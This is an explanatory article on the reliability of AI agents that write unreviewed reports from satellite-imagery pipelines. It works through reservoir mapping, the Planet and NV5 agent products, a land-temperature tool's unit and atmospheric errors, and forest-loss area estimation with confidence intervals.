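# Reliability of AI agents that write reports from automated geospatial pipelines without human review

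## How an AI agent turns satellite images into a report

A geospatial pipeline is a chain of processing steps that turns satellite or aerial images of the Earth into maps, measurements and statistics. Governments, companies and researchers have used such pipelines for decades to estimate harvests, track deforestation and map floods. For most of that time, people ran the software and wrote the reports, but language models can now do both. A model working as an agent plans the steps, calls the image-processing tools, reads their output and writes the answer or report. Sometimes nobody checks the report before someone acts on it, and some intelligence products already go out labeled as fully machine-generated.

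The accuracy of an AI agent's report depends mostly on how the software processes the satellite images before the agent starts writing.

### From sensor values to a sentence

A satellite image is a grid of pixels, each holding the values the sensor recorded for one patch of ground. A band is one layer of those values, covering one slice of the spectrum, such as green or near-infrared light. Resolution is the size of the patch each pixel covers. In the standard images from Planet, an American satellite imaging company, that patch is about 3 metres across. A mask is the set of pixels that a tool assigns to one class or object, such as water or a building. A coordinate system ties each pixel to a place on the Earth, and the choice of system also affects measured areas. For example, the flat projection used by most web maps doubles areas at 45 degrees latitude.

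Suppose one of these satellites photographs a reservoir. (The figures here are invented, but the steps are standard.) The sensor produces raw numbers that depend on the instrument's sensitivity and on how much light hit the detector, which varies with the height of the sun. Calibration converts these numbers into reflectance, the share of incoming sunlight that comes back up. A further correction estimates how much light haze and water vapour added or removed, which gives an estimate of the reflectance of the ground itself. Without these corrections, two images of the same unchanged lake taken on different days would not be comparable.

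Clouds come next. A tool marks the pixels that show cloud or cloud shadow, and later steps leave them out. Planet lists this masking of unusable data among the routine ways to prepare imagery, next to calculating indices, which are simple formulas that combine bands. A common index for water is

(green − near-infrared) / (green + near-infrared)

Water absorbs most near-infrared light, and leaves reflect a lot of it. A water pixel with reflectances of 0.08 in green and 0.02 in near-infrared scores 0.6, while a grass pixel with 0.08 and 0.40 scores about −0.67. The tool creates a water mask by labeling every pixel above some threshold, often one near zero, as water. Many systems produce the mask with a trained neural network instead of a formula.

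A zonal statistic then turns the mask into a number by summarising all the pixels inside a boundary, for instance as a count or an average. If the reservoir's mask contains 200,000 pixels, and each covers 3 by 3 metres, the water covers 1.8 million square metres, or 180 hectares. The language model uses that figure to write, "The reservoir covered 180 hectares on 3 June."

By this point, the result no longer includes the threshold, the share of the reservoir that lay under cloud, or any record of the shoreline pixels that were half water and half mud. The model may never have received this information. If a tool returns only "180", the model has no basis for qualifying that number.

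### Fixed pipelines and agents

In a fixed pipeline, engineers choose the steps in advance. Planet's monitoring service for European farm subsidies works this way. According to Planet, the software extracts reflectances over each field, converts them into vegetation indices, and filters out clouds and outliers. It then looks for patterns in the resulting time series. For example, a sharp drop in greenness followed by a recovery suggests that the farmer mowed the field. Finally, the software gives the field a green, yellow or red code for compliance with the subsidy rules. A developer could add a language model at the end of such a pipeline to turn the codes into paragraphs, and the model would not influence the codes.

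An AI agent puts together the sequence of processing steps itself. *Agentic GeoAI*, an overview from Geoawesome, a trade publication for mapping professionals, compares this with the older way of working, using a flood as the example. Analysts used to download rainfall forecasts, update the hydrological models, request satellite images and draw the evacuation maps by hand. With an agent, they state the goal, and it fetches the images, runs the simulations and recommends routes.

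Test results are a much better guide to future errors for a fixed pipeline than for an agent. A fixed pipeline runs the same steps on every field in every season, so engineers who measure its errors once have a fair idea of its errors next time, at least while conditions stay similar. An agent may assemble a different chain of tools for each question, one that nobody has tested. Even if every tool in the chain is well tested, the agent can still give it an image from the wrong month, or apply a threshold that suits clear lakes to a muddy river.

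*Trusting AI-generated results*, a documentation page for the electricity-demand data toolkit dsgrid, warns that the same question can produce different database queries in different sessions, possibly with different results. It adds that a query can run without errors and still be incorrect. Geospatial tools can fail in the same way, returning a wrong output without reporting a fault, which is known as a silent error.

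### Three places where a report can go wrong

An error can enter at the measurement (the mask, count or reading that a tool takes from the image), at the statistic calculated from the measurement, or at the sentence about the statistic. A language model at the end of a fixed pipeline can introduce errors only in the sentence and in any arithmetic it does, while an agent can introduce them at all three stages.

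Each kind of error could produce a false statement such as "The reservoir grew by 10% between May and June."

- **Measurement.** The water covered 200,000 pixels in both months. In June a cloud threw a shadow on the bank, and shadow is dark, as water is. The tool added 20,000 shadow pixels to the June mask, so 180 hectares became 198.
- **Statistic.** The water covered 220,000 pixels in both months, and both masks are correct for every pixel they cover. But in May a cloud hid 20,000 pixels of water, and the cloud mask rightly removed them. The agent compared the 180 hectares visible in May with the 198 visible in June, as though the two images had shown the same ground.
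- **Sentence.** The masks are correct and so is the comparison: 198 hectares this June against 180 in June of last year. The model wrote "May".

The report prints the same sentence, with the same percentage, in all three cases. Someone who has only the report cannot tell which cause produced it, and usually has no reason to try, because 10% growth is unremarkable for a reservoir. A reader with local knowledge will catch some errors. Geoawesome gives the example of AI systems that infer roads, bridges or paths where none exist, and anybody who lives nearby would notice an invented bridge, but they would not notice that an area is off by a tenth. Even a suspicious reader who knows that it hardly rained in May learns only that something is wrong. To find the error, that reader needs the two masks, the cloud cover in each image and the calculation that combined the masks.

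The errors also need different fixes, so it helps to know where each one arose. A better water detector would fix the shadow error but not the 20,000 hidden pixels. Checking the text against the computed figures would catch only the "May" error.

### What counts as human review

Human review means that a person checks the particular report before its release. The definition is narrow because people also do a great deal of work on these systems at other times, which descriptions of the systems can easily confuse with review.

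Some of that work is labelling, in which people outline lakes or buildings in thousands of images so that a network can learn from them. Some is design, such as choosing a threshold, and some is validation, in which people compare a system's output with a better source. NASA (2026), for instance, assessed the reflectance values of Planet's SuperDove satellites in all eight bands, using 2,986 images taken between January 2021 and December 2024 at four sites in RadCalNet, a network of instrumented ground stations. This assessment helps people who use SuperDove data judge how far to trust the images at the start of the pipeline, but it can't detect errors an agent makes later, such as putting the wrong month into a sentence in November 2026.

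Planet's farm monitoring service also includes an application that organises expert review of the compliance codes for individual parcels of land. An expert looks at the decision for a particular field and the evidence behind it, which is review in the narrow sense if it happens before the decision takes effect.

A stored log of everything the agent did does not count as human review, and neither does a reader's opportunity to open the source images, because each only makes a check possible. The definition sets no standard for the reviewer, so a manager's quick read-through would count, though it would probably miss all three of the reservoir errors. It would also not meet the standard in dsgrid's documentation, which tells users to keep AI-generated results out of reports and decisions until someone who understands the underlying data has independently verified them.

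### Planet's research mode and NV5's GeoAgent

Customers can already use systems of this kind. In a submission to the US government, Planet (2025) said it was using models that read both images and text, such as Anthropic's Claude, to answer questions about its imagery, improve the monitoring of sites and summarise key results. In May 2026 it had a fuller agent in private beta, according to Via Satellite's *Planet is Building an Agentic Geospatial AI Query* (2026), and it later opened the beta to anyone with an account.

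Planet's *How Agentic AI Transforms Earth Observation Into Actionable Intelligence* describes two ways to use an AI agent. Users can ask a quick question, such as where to find construction sites in Florida, and see matching places on a map within seconds. For longer investigations, they can use a research mode, in which the agent studies a site over time, interprets features such as cleared land, new foundations, orange cranes and plumes of steam, and compiles a shareable report with embedded satellite images. In another demonstration, on a data center in Tennessee, Planet reports that the agent supplied images from before and after construction, added context from public web pages and brought up tools for measuring the building's footprint.

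So a measurement in a research-mode report can be a model's interpretation of an image ("there is a crane here") rather than a pixel count, and the sentence next to it can be based only on a web page. A reader would have to separate these sources before checking any of them.

Planet's description of the research mode does not mention anyone reviewing the agent's report before it reaches the user. The company sums up the experience as "Just a question, and a report." Only the user is in a position to check the report, and Planet aims the product at people without geospatial training, including insurance adjusters, infrastructure managers and government officials.

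Planet launched the free Planet AI app on 5 November 2026. It stresses that all the AI's conclusions rest on original satellite images that users can view, which should reduce the risk from hallucinations, the Chinese technology news site IT Home reported in IT之家's *Planet AI邀你“向地球提问”* (2026). Anyone can use the images to check whether a warehouse stands at a site, but hardly anyone can tell by eye that a reservoir covers 180 hectares rather than 198. The images also help more with checking what the agent found than with noticing what it missed. For example, IT之家 describes how compliance teams could use the app to pick out, within minutes, the industrial sites near waterways that they should inspect first, a job that could take days by hand. Inspectors will soon discover if a site on the list is harmless, but they may never visit a polluting site that the agent left out.

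NV5, an American engineering and geospatial firm, sells GeoAgent, an agent that is closer to the classical pipeline. It runs the tools of ENVI, NV5's established image-analysis software, through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other programs. NV5's brochure *AI-Driven Geospatial Insights for Your Entire Organization* contrasts the agent with an assistant: "A copilot helps you do the work. GeoAgent actually does the work!" GeoAgent's outputs include map layers, annotated images and summaries of the processing.

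NV5's white paper *Agentic AI* describes a user who uploads data and asks the agent to find critical minerals such as neodymium in the Mountain Pass area of California. The agent identifies the relevant part of the spectrum, selects the analytical methods, runs them and explains in plain language what it did. The user chooses none of these steps, and a user who needs the agent is unlikely to know whether they were the right ones.

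NV5 says more about review than Planet does. GeoAgent records every step and parameter, which NV5 says is useful "for review and defense" of the results. Experienced analysts can adjust the methods and keep control of the final output. But NV5 does not describe any check that a person must complete before release. The agent asks for human input "only when needed", and NV5 presents publishing results directly into operational systems as an advantage because decisions do not have to wait for an analyst.

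Some errors would be easier to find in the log than others. An expert who read it could find the reservoir's mismatched cloud cover, if the agent had recorded the cloud masks, or see that the comparison was with last year. The shadow on the bank would be harder to catch, because the log would show the water tool running normally with a sensible threshold. The expert would have to look at the image to find the mistake. In one of NV5's own examples, the agent detects floodwater, works out which roads it crosses and publishes the result to systems that support an evacuation. Checking the log would take the evacuation planners time, and saving that time is a large part of what NV5 is selling.

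## A land temperature report written from four statistics

NV5's agent logs its processing steps, so an expert can at least search the log for mistakes. *A Framework for Automated Multi-Source Satellite Data Analytics and LLM-Based Report Generation* (Alhammadi and Al Jawarneh, 2026) describes a simpler tool, which calculates land surface temperature from the images of Landsat, a series of US government satellites. A language model then receives only the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the temperatures, plus the scene name, resolution and geographic reference. It writes a short paragraph on possible heat islands, temperature gradients and anomalies, which the tool saves in a text report. The paper does not describe anyone checking the paragraph first.

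This is a fixed pipeline with a language model at the end. The paper correctly notes that the model does not affect the temperature calculation. But the model can still make claims that the four statistics don't support, and it has almost no way to detect a wrong temperature.

### How the tool calculates temperature

Land surface temperature is the temperature of whatever faces the satellite, such as sand, leaves or roofs. It can differ a lot from the air temperature in a weather report, because sunlit sand gets much hotter than the air above it.

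A Landsat sensor measures the thermal infrared radiation that arrives from each patch of ground and stores the result as a whole number, Q. The tool converts Q into radiance, L, which is the strength of the radiation in physical units. The constants M and A come from a metadata file that accompanies each image:

(1) L = M × Q + A

Next comes the brightness temperature, T_B. This is the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give off that much radiation. K1 and K2 are two more constants from the metadata:

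(2) T_B = K2 / ln(K1/L + 1) − 273.15

Real surfaces give off slightly less radiation than a perfect emitter at the same temperature. The fraction they do give off is their emissivity, ε. Because of this shortfall, the brightness temperature is a little too low, and the tool raises it:

(3) T = T_B / (1 + (λ × T_B / c₂) × ln ε)

Here λ is the wavelength of the radiation, and c₂ is a physical constant, 0.014388 metre-kelvins. The tool does not measure emissivity. It estimates it from how green the ground looks:

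(4) ε = 0.004 × P + 0.986

(5) P = ((NDVI − NDVI_min) / (NDVI_max − NDVI_min))²

(6) NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

NDVI is a vegetation index with the same form as the water index used for the reservoir. P estimates the share of the pixel that plants cover, so the emissivity ranges from 0.986 for bare ground to 0.990 for dense vegetation.

### The case for the tool

Alhammadi and Al Jawarneh built the tool because doing these steps by hand is slow and error-prone. In ArcGIS Pro, a widely used mapping program, a user has to find the right bands, copy constants from the metadata file and run a series of formulas. One wrong constant would make the whole map wrong. The tool recognises Landsat 7, 8 or 9 from the file name, selects the bands and constants automatically, and can process a folder of images.

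The tool processed one image in 3 minutes 52 seconds, including the language model's paragraph, while the manual calculation took 11 minutes 33 seconds. Five images took the tool 11 minutes 16 seconds. The manual time for five, 57 minutes 45 seconds, is an estimate that multiplies the time for one image by five. The actual time might differ, because a user could speed up with practice or slow down from tiredness.

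The paper also argues that the written summary speeds up decisions and helps people without technical training. That seems fair, since many readers can't interpret a standard deviation. The tool saves the intermediate maps, so a specialist could check each step. Without an access key for the model, the report contains only the numbers.

However, the time comparison leaves out an easier option, the free, finished temperature maps from the US Geological Survey (USGS), which also distributes the Landsat images. According to USGS's *Landsat Collection 2 Surface Temperature*, users only have to multiply each stored value by 0.00341802 and add 149 to get the temperature in kelvin. The maps have gaps where emissivity data are missing, which cover 3.71% of the world's land according to *Development of an Uncertainty Workflow* (Hassanzadeh, Mancini and colleagues, 2025). Everywhere else, they include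 an atmospheric correction and an uncertainty estimate, neither of which the new tool provides.

### Shuffling the pixels

A heat island is a built-up area that is warmer than its surroundings. To find one, an analyst has to know where the hot pixels are, and the four statistics contain no information about location.

A temperature map of 100 by 100 pixels might have 400 pixels at 48 °C and the other 9,600 at 36 °C. The minimum is then 36 °C, the maximum 48 °C, the mean 36.48 °C and the standard deviation about 2.35 °C, wherever the hot pixels are. If they form a block over the town centre, the town has a heat island, but if the block lies over empty desert, it doesn't. If they are scattered evenly across the map, there is no hot area.

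In any temperature map, the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum do not depend on where the pixels are. The mean and standard deviation are calculated from sums, which are the same whatever the order of their terms, and the minimum and maximum are the smallest and largest values. Shuffling all the pixels at random would therefore leave the four statistics unchanged, but a heat island would almost certainly disappear.

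The metadata would not change either. The model would receive the same input for the real map and the shuffled one, and would have no basis for describing them differently. A more capable model could not tell the maps apart either, because the information is missing from its input.

A capable model might still write something true. It could infer from the scene name and coordinates that the image shows Ras Al Khaimah, the emirate in the north of the United Arab Emirates where the tool was tested. It might then add from general knowledge that the mountains are cooler than the plains. But it would write the same on a day when the image showed the opposite, and readers would take the sentence for a satellite observation.

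Temperature gradients have the same problem, since a gradient is a change from one place to another. The four statistics give only slightly more information about anomalies. A maximum of 50 °C means that at least one pixel reached 50 °C in the calculation, but the cause could be a single metal roof or a whole plain of hot gravel. The mean and standard deviation limit how many pixels can be unusual, because at most a quarter of any set of numbers can lie two or more standard deviations from the mean, but they don't show where those pixels are.

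The resolution in the metadata could also mislead the model. Landsat temperature maps have 30-metre pixels, but the thermal sensors on Landsat 8 and 9 measure patches about 100 metres across, and the processing software fills in the finer grid. A model given the 30-metre figure might describe detail too fine for the sensors to measure.

### Celsius in a formula that needs kelvin

The equations also mix units. Equation 2 subtracts 273.15 to convert kelvin to degrees Celsius. USGS publishes the same formula without the subtraction. Equation 3 then uses the Celsius result, but it works only in kelvin because it comes from radiation physics, where temperature is measured from absolute zero.

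The size of the error can be calculated for bare ground with an emissivity of 0.986 and a brightness temperature of 40 °C (313.15 K). The paper's table lists the Landsat 8 thermal band as 10.6 to 11.19 micrometres, with a midpoint of 10.895 micrometres.

- **In kelvin:** λ × T_B / c₂ is 0.2371, and ln 0.986 is −0.0141. The bottom of the fraction is therefore 0.99666, and T is 314.20 K. The correction is 1.05 degrees.
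- **In Celsius:** λ × T_B / c₂ is only 0.0303. The bottom of the fraction is 0.99957, and T is 40.02 °C. The correction is 0.02 degrees.

Using Celsius instead of kelvin in the formula nearly eliminates the emissivity correction, so the calculated ground temperature is about one degree too low. *Comment on Yu et al. Land Surface Temperature Retrieval from Landsat 8* (2024) lists several wavelengths for this band, from about 10.81 to 10.90 micrometres, but the choice among them changes the correction calculated in kelvin by less than 0.01 degrees.

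Neither the map nor the four statistics would give a reader reason to suspect this error. On bare ground the shortfall is 0.95 degrees at 25 °C and 1.09 degrees at 50 °C, so the whole map shifts by nearly the same amount. It looks the same as a correct map, and the standard deviation barely changes.

The code may be correct even though the printed equations are not. The paper labels the result of equation 2 as kelvin, which contradicts the subtraction of 273.15. Perhaps the code subtracts 273.15 only at the end. Running the code on one pixel would show whether it is correct.

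Geography Realm's *How to Use ArcGIS Pro to Calculate Land Surface Temperature (LST) from Landsat Imagery* also converts to Celsius early, at the brightness temperature step. A teaching exercise from WV View applies a formula of the same form and then treats the result as Celsius. An agent that writes its own processing code could easily copy the early conversion from such material.

### Clouds, humid air and sand

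Alhammadi and Al Jawarneh leave cloud masking and atmospheric correction to future work. Either can change the statistics by more than the unit error does.

Cloud tops are usually much colder than the ground below. Suppose the clear ground in an image averages 40 °C, with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and clouds at 5 °C cover 5% of the pixels. Without a cloud mask, the minimum becomes 5 °C, the mean drops to 38.25 °C and the standard deviation more than doubles, to about 8.6 degrees. A language model could mistake this spread for strong temperature contrasts on the ground.

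The published minimum for Ras Al Khaimah, about 25 °C, makes thick, high cloud unlikely in that image. Thin cloud is harder to rule out because it lets some of the ground's radiation through, so the measurement can look like a normal temperature for cooler ground.

The tool could have used the cloud mask supplied with the raw data, which flags cloud, thin high cloud and cloud shadow in each pixel, according to USGS's *Landsat Collection 2 Quality Assessment Bands*. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that the mask's detection software, which is about 95% accurate, can mistake bright sand and aluminium roofs for cloud. In a desert emirate, the mask might therefore remove some cloud-free ground, so the report should state how many pixels it removed.

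The air affects every pixel, even on a clear day. Arab, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancements to the USGS Landsat Level 2 surface temperature and emissivity product*, give the radiance that reaches the satellite as

L = (ε × B + (1 − ε) × L↓) × τ + L↑

B is the radiance of a perfect emitter at the ground's temperature. L↓ is radiation from the sky, a little of which the ground reflects. The air transmits a fraction τ of the radiation the ground emits and reflects, and adds its own, L↑. For the official maps, USGS estimates L↓, τ and L↑ from weather data on temperature and humidity at 42 levels of the atmosphere. The new tool's equations omit all three, which amounts to assuming there is no air.

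Water vapour matters most here. In simulations by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, less thermal radiation reached the sensor as the amount of vapour rose. In an illustrative case, the ground is at 45 °C with an emissivity of 0.986, humid air lets through 80% of the radiation, and L↑ and L↓ are 1.7 and 2.7 in the usual units of radiance. The tool's formulas, done correctly in kelvin, would then give about 40.5 °C, 4.5 degrees too low. For ground at 25 °C under the same air, they would give 24.2 °C, 0.8 degrees too low.

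Humid air can lower the measured temperature most where the ground is hottest, so a true range of 20 degrees would appear as about 16. The maximum, the mean and the standard deviation would all be too low. If the air were more humid at the coast than in the mountains, the map could also show a temperature gradient that did not exist on the ground.

Sand is another problem because equation 4 gives all bare ground nearly the same emissivity. Arab and colleagues note that greenness and emissivity are only weakly related in deserts, and they identify wrong emissivity as the main limitation over land, even for the official maps. Suppose a town and the surrounding sand are both at 45 °C, but the sand's true emissivity is 0.95 while the town's is 0.986. Ignoring the atmosphere and reflected sky radiation, the tool would show the sand about 2.8 degrees cooler than the town. An analyst with the full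 map could then report a heat island that did not exist.

### How accurate is 25 to 50 °C?

The paper reports temperatures of about 25 to 50 °C in Ras Al Khaimah. It calls this a reasonable range for the emirate and cites it as evidence that the mapping is accurate. It does not compare the map with ground thermometer readings or with the official USGS map of the same scene.

Plausibility is a weak test. A map that was one degree too cool throughout would pass it, and so would one in which humid air had lowered the estimates for the hottest ground by four or five degrees. The paper says the range fits the local weather, but weather stations measure air temperature, while the tool estimates ground temperature, so agreement between the two would not prove much.

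Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Three Land Surface Temperature Products From Landsat Series*, compared official Landsat temperatures with ground measurements from five networks of stations, using data from 2009 to 2019. The USGS temperatures were 0.96 K (0.96°C) too high on average, with a typical error (the root-mean-square error) of 2.51 K (2.51°C). If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of readings would fall within 4.5°C of the true value after correcting for the average bias.

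The accuracy of Landsat temperatures varies a good deal with the surface. Arab and colleagues compared them with 6,182 reference values from lakes, coasts, grassland, forest and desert. Errors over water were small. USGS's current method, which uses a single thermal band like the new tool, tended to read too warm over hot ground. Among the sites with ground instruments, this warm bias was largest at two stations on the gravel plains of the Namib Desert, which probably resemble Ras Al Khaimah more than the water sites do.

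None of these error figures applies directly to the new tool, and only a test of the tool itself could establish its accuracy. The official maps correct for the atmosphere and use measured emissivity for most land, so the tool probably has larger errors in humid air. Its errors may also go in a different direction.

The official product also includes an uncertainty estimate for each pixel, roughly equivalent to the margin of error on an estimate of lost forest area. USGS calls this layer ST_QA and gives its values in kelvin. According to Digital Earth Africa's *Landsat Collection 2 Level-2 Surface Temperature*, the files store these values as whole numbers that users multiply by 0.01, so a stored 250 means 2.5 K.

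Arab and colleagues explain how USGS calculates this uncertainty. The software combines the uncertainties of the sensor, the atmospheric data and the emissivity, allowing for correlations between the atmospheric errors. It then adds a term that is larger for pixels closer to a cloud. For Landsat 8, the sensor contributes only 0.3 K, so most of a large uncertainty comes from the other sources.

The cloud term sometimes makes the uncertainty estimate too high. Hassanzadeh and colleagues show an image from July 2022 with no visible clouds, in which false cloud detections raised the uncertainty across many pixels. Their proposed replacement uses water vapour estimates instead of the distance to clouds. Arab and colleagues report that this method understated the real errors in initial tests, and developers added another term. USGS plans to drop the cloud-distance term from its next version of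 the data, due no earlier than December 2028.

Turning the layer into an uncertainty for the mean of a whole image also takes care. Neighbouring pixels have related errors because they lie under the same humid air and share the same assumptions about emissivity, so the mean could easily be off by a full degree. Treating the errors as independent would hide this. A map of the emirate, at its reported area of 2,478 square kilometres, would contain about 2.75 million pixels, and if each had an independent error of 2 K, the error of the mean would be only about 0.001 K.

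### What a defensible paragraph could say

With only the published range and the known limits of the method, a language model could have written:

> In this Landsat 8 image of Ras Al Khaimah, calculated ground temperatures ranged from about 25 to 50 °C. Ground temperature can differ greatly from air temperature. The calculation did not remove clouds or correct for the atmosphere, so hot ground may have been several degrees hotter than shown. These figures do not show where the hottest areas were.

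The model would need those limits in its input, since it cannot work them out from the four statistics. The scene name could supply the date. Landsat satellites pass over between 10:00 and 10:30 in the morning, local time, so the paragraph could add that the maximum is a mid-morning value and not the day's peak.

To support any claim about a heat island, the tool would need to process the image further. It could mask the clouds, outline the built-up area with a land-cover map, and calculate the average temperatures inside and outside that area. It could also start from the official temperature map and include the uncertainty layer. ArcGIS Pro can do all of this, and the language model would then have two averages to compare.

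Comparing nearby zones cancels errors that affect both equally. A unit error of one degree would almost disappear from the difference, and so would much of the effect of humid air if the humidity was similar over both zones. Errors in emissivity would remain wherever the surfaces differ. If the town averaged 43.1 °C and the surrounding sand 41.6 °C, a careful report would give the difference of 1.5 degrees and add that a wrong emissivity for the sand could account for all of it.

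## Forest loss reported with and without a margin of error

The official Landsat temperature maps include an uncertainty estimate for each pixel, which a report could quote. A forest loss map may give each pixel only a label, such as "loss" or "no loss". The easiest way to get an area from such a map is pixel counting, which means multiplying the number of pixels in a class by the area of one pixel. The reservoir's 180-hectare figure came from pixel counting.

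*Forest-Chat* (2026) describes an AI agent, built on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, that runs change-detection tools on pairs of forest images and writes up the results without human intervention. The system validates its output, which keeps the tool calls reliable and the format consistent but can't detect errors in the underlying forest map.

### Why pixel counts are biased

A pixel count includes land that the map wrongly labels as loss, and it leaves out loss that the map missed:

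pixel count = true loss + false loss − missed loss

The count is right only if the false loss and the missed loss cover equal areas. Otherwise it is biased, meaning too high or too low, and more computing power or a second run on the same map won't correct it.

The count also has no margin of error. Pollsters can calculate one from how much samples of voters vary, but a pixel count includes every pixel, so it has no sampling error. Its uncertainty comes entirely from mislabeled pixels, and the map does not record which pixels those are.

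The Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, through which space agencies coordinate their work, endorses the protocol *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025). The protocol calls pixel counting a naïve estimate and recommends estimating areas from a reference sample instead. A reference sample is a set of locations whose true class is known from a better source than the map. The protocol describes a map that has not been checked in this way as "just a prototype or an untested hypothesis".

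### 640 pixels checked by analysts

*Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2014) uses a hypothetical example to show how to report forest loss with a margin of error. The example map covers 900,000 hectares and shows forest change between 2000 and 2010. It labels 200,000 Landsat pixels, each covering 0.09 hectares, as deforestation, so counting pixels gives 18,000 hectares of forest loss.

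The reference sample consists of 640 pixels, chosen at random within each of the map's four classes. Three analysts inspect every one of them in Landsat and Google Earth images and decide what really happened there. An error matrix compares the map's labels (rows) with the analysts' labels (columns):

| Map label | Loss | Gain | Stable forest | Stable non-forest | Pixels checked | Mapped area (ha) |
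|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 66 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 75 | 18,000 |
| Gain | 0 | 55 | 8 | 12 | 75 | 13,500 |
| Stable forest | 1 | 0 | 153 | 11 | 165 | 288,000 |
| Stable non-forest | 2 | 1 | 9 | 313 | 325 | 580,500 |

The analysts confirmed loss in 66 of the 75 pixels that the map labels as loss. They also found loss in three pixels that the map labels as stable.

Sampling each class separately (stratified sampling) guarantees enough checks on the rare classes. If the 640 pixels had been drawn at random from the whole map, only about 13 would have been mapped as loss. Because stratified sampling covers the classes unevenly, the area calculation has to correct for it. An agent that skipped this correction and multiplied the region's area by the share of loss in the whole sample, 69 of 640, would report about 97,000 hectares of loss.

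### From the error matrix to hectares

The correct method multiplies the mapped area of each class by the share of its checked pixels that turned out to be loss:

| Map label | Calculation | Estimated loss (ha) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 18,000 × 66/75 | 15,840.0 |
| Gain | 13,500 × 0/75 | 0.0 |
| Stable forest | 288,000 × 1/165 | 1,745.5 |
| Stable non-forest | 580,500 × 2/325 | 3,572.3 |
| Total | | 21,157.8 |

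So the estimate is 21,158 hectares. Of the mapped 18,000 hectares, 2,160 are false loss, and the map missed another 5,318.

In general form, let W be the share of the map in a class, n the number of pixels checked in that class and k the number of those that the analysts labelled as loss. The estimated share of the region that lost forest is

p = sum over the classes of W × k/n

and its standard error, which measures how much p would vary from one random sample to another, is

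S = square root of the sum over the classes of W² × (k/n) × (1 − k/n) / (n − 1)

For the example, the four terms under the root are:

- **Loss:** 0.020² × 0.88 × 0.12 / 74 = 0.00000057
- **Gain:** 0
- **Stable forest:** 0.320² × (1/165) × (164/165) / 164 = 0.00000376
- **Stable non-forest:** 0.645² × (2/325) × (323/325) / 324 = 0.00000785

They add up to 0.00001219, and the square root is 0.00349. Multiplying by 900,000 hectares gives a standard error of 3,142 hectares, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 6,158 hectares. (One line of the paper gives the standard error as 34,097 pixels. The data give 34,907, which is also the only value that fits the paper's own margin, so two digits must have changed places.)

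The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 15,000 to 27,316 hectares. The pixel count of 18,000 hectares lies inside it, so this sample does not prove that the map shows too little loss. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3,000 hectares below the pixel count to about 9,000 hectares above it.

### How a 95% accurate map can miss a quarter of the loss

The map in the example has the right label for about 95% of the region. A reader could easily take that to mean the loss figure is within 5% of the truth.

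Forest loss covers only about 2% of the region, so the map's overall accuracy depends almost entirely on the land that didn't change. If the map labelled all its loss pixels as stable forest instead, it would still be about 93% accurate.

The missed loss makes up only 0.6% of the land that the map labels as stable. Because that land covers 868,500 hectares, the missed loss amounts to 5,318 hectares, a quarter of all the loss. Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates*, examine this problem of rare misses in large classes.

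The same misses produce most of the margin of error. Each of the three pixels where the analysts found missed loss represents more than 1,700 hectares, and together they account for about 95% of the variance (the sum under the square root). If the random sample had not included those three, the formula would have given 15,840 ± 1,333 hectares, a lower estimate with a much smaller margin, from the same map. A margin that depends on three pixels is rough, and Tyukavina and colleagues describe the choice of method for such intervals as an area of ongoing research.

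Analysts can reduce this problem by sampling the land next to mapped loss as a separate class, because missed loss often lies there, for example at the edge of a clearing. Suppose all the missed loss lay in a strip of 45,000 hectares, and the analysts labelled 75 pixels there and found loss in nine. Each of the nine would represent only 600 hectares, and the margin of error would drop to about 3,600 hectares without increasing the total number of labels.

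### Two sentences about the same map

An agent that has only the pixel count would write something like this:

> The region lost 18,000 hectares of forest between 2000 and 2010.

The data support this:

> The region lost about 21,000 hectares of forest between 2000 and 2010 (95% confidence interval: 15,000 to 27,000 hectares). The estimate comes from 640 randomly selected pixels that three analysts checked in satellite images.

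If the government had promised to keep the loss below 20,000 hectares, a reader of the first version would conclude that it had succeeded, while a reader of the second would see that the data can't show whether it had. The difference can affect payments, because some climate programmes pay countries for reducing forest loss. International climate reporting also requires countries to quantify the uncertainty in their estimates of changes in forest carbon, according to *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a set of guidelines for mapmakers.

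As with the temperature report, a language model could write the second version only if the pipeline gave it the interval.

### Subtracting one year's map from another

Agents often have to report what changed between two years. The obvious method, subtracting one year's forest pixel count from the other's, can turn small differences between the two maps' errors into a large false change.

In a hypothetical region of 900,000 hectares, 300,000 hectares are forest, and none of this changes between 2020 and 2025. The 2020 map misses 5% of the forest and labels 2% of the other land as forest, so it shows 285,000 + 12,000 = 297,000 hectares. The 2025 map misses 8% of the forest and labels 1.5% of the other land as forest, so it shows 276,000 + 9,000 = 285,000 hectares. Both maps are more than 96% accurate, but subtracting one total from the other gives a false loss of 12,000 hectares.

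Comparing the maps pixel by pixel can be worse. If the errors in the two maps were independent, about 34,600 hectares would appear to change from forest to something else, and 22,600 hectares would appear to change to forest. Tyukavina and colleagues warn against such comparisons, giving the example of maps with 20% errors. With two classes and independent errors, 32% of the unchanged pixels in those maps would appear to have changed. In practice, some errors cancel out because they repeat from year to year, such as when a shaded slope always looks like forest.

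Mapping the change directly, as in the 2000 to 2010 example, avoids much of this, but comparing two periods still needs care. If the pixel counts were 18,000 hectares of loss in one decade and 22,000 in the next, an agent might report a 22% increase. But if each decade's estimate had a margin of 6,158 hectares and came from a separate sample, the margin on the difference would be about 8,700 hectares, too large to distinguish an increase of 4,000 from no increase.

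A change in the satellite can also look like a change on the ground. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarthRecord*, tested twelve AI agents on questions about land change, using up to four decades of satellite data. For 22 of the questions, the researchers altered the data from one satellite and left the other satellites' data unchanged. In most cases, they scaled the values by up to 20% from 2018 onward. Of the previously correct answers, 53.5% became wrong. As a control, the researchers removed a random 5% of the clear images, which changed only 12% of the answers.

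One of these questions was whether a stable forest in northern Argentina had become less green. After the researchers lowered the values from the Terra satellite, one agent noted that a second satellite, Aqua, showed no significant decline, but it still answered that greenness had decreased. Agents named the instrument as the cause in only 3.5% of the failed runs. These questions covered quantities such as greenness and snow, which an agent can compute directly, but the same mistake could affect a comparison of forest maps from different sensors.

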